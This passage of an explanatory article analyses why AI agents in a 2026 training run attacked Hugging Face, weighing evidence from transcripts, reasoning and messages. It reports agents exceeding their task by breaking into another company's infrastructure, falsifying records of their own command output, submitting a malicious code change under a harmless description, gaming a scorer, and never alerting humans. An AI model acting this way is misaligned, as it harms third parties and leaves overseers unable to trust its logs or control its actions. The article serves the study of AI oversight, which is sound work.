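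The agents' actions before the attack are more informative. For much of the previous two days, they had tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones and to falsify the records of their own actions. Some risked their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. These actions make more sense as preparation for fooling a scorer than as a roundabout way to find an answer. They show what the group was working on when the attack began, though an individual agent could have joined for another reason.

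The end of the attack might also have helped identify the agents' goal, since agents seeking information about the scorer should lose interest when they find none. Activity did fall sharply on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think the lack of useful results contributed. But a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment that morning, probably because something external shut them down.

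### How firm the finding is

Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces for itself while working out what to do. To study motives, they took 100 agents that had joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and had an AI model label the reasons each one gave, allowing several per agent.

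| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

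These counts barely separate the two main goals, because at least 86 agents must have had both. The AI model also assigned each agent a primary motive, which was understanding the scorer or getting its code for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues caution that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents in the smaller group may have wanted the runs for some purpose other than finding a solution. They do not quantify their confidence, and say they did not have time to inspect the labels carefully.

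The sample also covers only agents that joined the attack after it had begun, so it may not show why others started the attack. The agent that prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials had found a restricted dataset of another model's runs on a similar benchmark, and thought the data might be useful. Another agent, which became one of the main coordinators, hoped to find "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task". That sounds closer to looking for a solution, although the agent added that even failed attempts could contain new ideas.

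The finding is best read as a claim about the group. Most agents in the sample seem to have been seeking the scorer, but a substantial minority may have been seeking solutions.

Greenblatt (2026) repeats that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason the agents gave. His summary, published on Redwood Research's site under the same title as the joint report, is not independent evidence, because he helped write that report.

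### OpenAI's description

OpenAI describes the agents' goal differently. In its technical report, it says that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and gives this as an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. It says that, with Hugging Face, the models attempted to find or steal a solution.

Much of the difference is in emphasis. OpenAI also reports that the models tried to make the evaluator think they hadn't cheated, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed plenty of interest in solutions. The investigations differed in scope too. OpenAI looked back over training runs, where cheating had become more common and mostly meant finding answers on public websites or in older versions of a program. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the week of the attack, and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.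 Their account is more convincing on this question because it explains why agents kept looking when they already had their flags.

The difference could affect how developers respond. Hiding the solutions better would remove the reason for an attack if the agents wanted solutions, but not if they wanted to understand the scorer.

Accounts also disagree about whether the agents were still doing their job. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), new details about the incident suggest that an agent "continued pursuing its assigned objective" after escaping. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be right, depending on what counts as the objective. The agents were still trying to get a passing score, but their task was to exploit one particular weakness, and breaking into another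 company did not help them do that.

Even the goal of a passing score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some of them asked another agent, which had a large budget left, to end its run early as an experiment. It worried about losing its own chance to pass, but eventually wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would reject it anyway, so it may have thought it had little to lose. It may also have wanted to help the others, or have treated their request as an instruction. One researcher pointed out to Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. Ending the run is efficient under any of these explanations.

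### What written reasoning adds

Agents' written reasoning can distinguish goals when their actions don't. Two agents may download the same file, but one may write that it hopes to find the scorer's code and the other that it wants a solution. The reasoning can also show what the agents believed, which matters here because they were wrong about the scorer. Without their reasoning and messages, an investigator would have had to guess why agents that had the flags didn't just submit them.

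An agent's reasoning can also suggest goals that observers would not have thought to include in a maze model or a formal measure of goal-directedness. A quarter of the agents in the sample were interested in resetting the program they had to attack, and some thought that Hugging Face might host it. The investigators couldn't establish whether the agents had any good reason to believe this. Someone watching only the attack probably wouldn't have considered that the agents might want to reset the program.

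Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that their behaviour was unintended. They found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning contradicts Fortune's suggestion in July that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating.

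Messages between agents are weaker evidence of what the sender wanted, because the sender wrote them to influence the recipient. When one agent hesitated to sacrifice its run, another replied that the hesitant agent had nothing to lose and that the information would save "hundreds". The reply shows what the second agent was asking for, but that agent may have chosen the argument because it was likely to persuade.

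Actions would normally be the firmest evidence of an agent's goals, but here the agents had tampered with the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, a command appeared to return output it had not produced. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, though they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the tampering found in the transcripts unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

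The agents made no comparable effort to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but one possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to account for a scorer reading it.

### How far to trust it

If an agent writes plainly about fooling the scorer, that is fairly strong evidence that it meant to. It is harder to infer an agent's goals from what it leaves out. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none in which it tried. Agents also rarely wrote about hiding their actions from people, but an agent might avoid detection out of habit without writing down a reason.

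Habit may also explain part of the attack. According to OpenAI, models had sometimes earned rewards in training by probing off-limits parts of their surroundings, and the main model did this more as one of its training runs went on. An agent with that tendency might start probing whenever it got stuck, and the purpose it wrote down might explain little of why it did so. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. In those cases, an agent's reasoning may not be definite enough for us to say which of two goals it was pursuing.

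The investigators also relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the agents' reasoning, because most of the transcripts were extremely long. The same model had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues checked selected passages themselves but say they can't exclude errors, or even deliberate deception, in the rest.

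One way to test an agent's written reasoning is to check whether it predicts what the agent does next. One agent proposed to the others that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. One of them objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get in, and the first agent seems to have dropped the plan. Another agent wrote that it should not use a credential that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. As far as the investigators know, it didn't use it, though it carried on with other parts of the attack. These two examples suggest that the reasoning sometimes guided behaviour, but they can't show how often.

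This kind of evidence may become harder to get. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Investigators struggled to tell the July agents' motives apart even though the agents often wrote bluntly about what they were trying to do. With less readable reasoning, investigators would have to rely more on actions, and many of the actions in this attack fitted both goals.

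Researchers could learn more about the agents' goals from their actions by changing the situation. For example, they could give agents a full description of the scorer at the start but leave the task solutions in a private dataset. Agents that wanted to learn about the scorer would no longer have that reason to break in, while agents looking for solutions would still have theirs. The investigators don't mention the infant studies, but this change would test the agents' goals much as removing the rectangle from the jumping circle's path tested the infants' expectations. OpenAI varied the conditions after the incident and found in preliminary experiments that models could become over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. This shows that the setting matters a great deal, but not which goal the agents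 had in July. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run a new test on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers.
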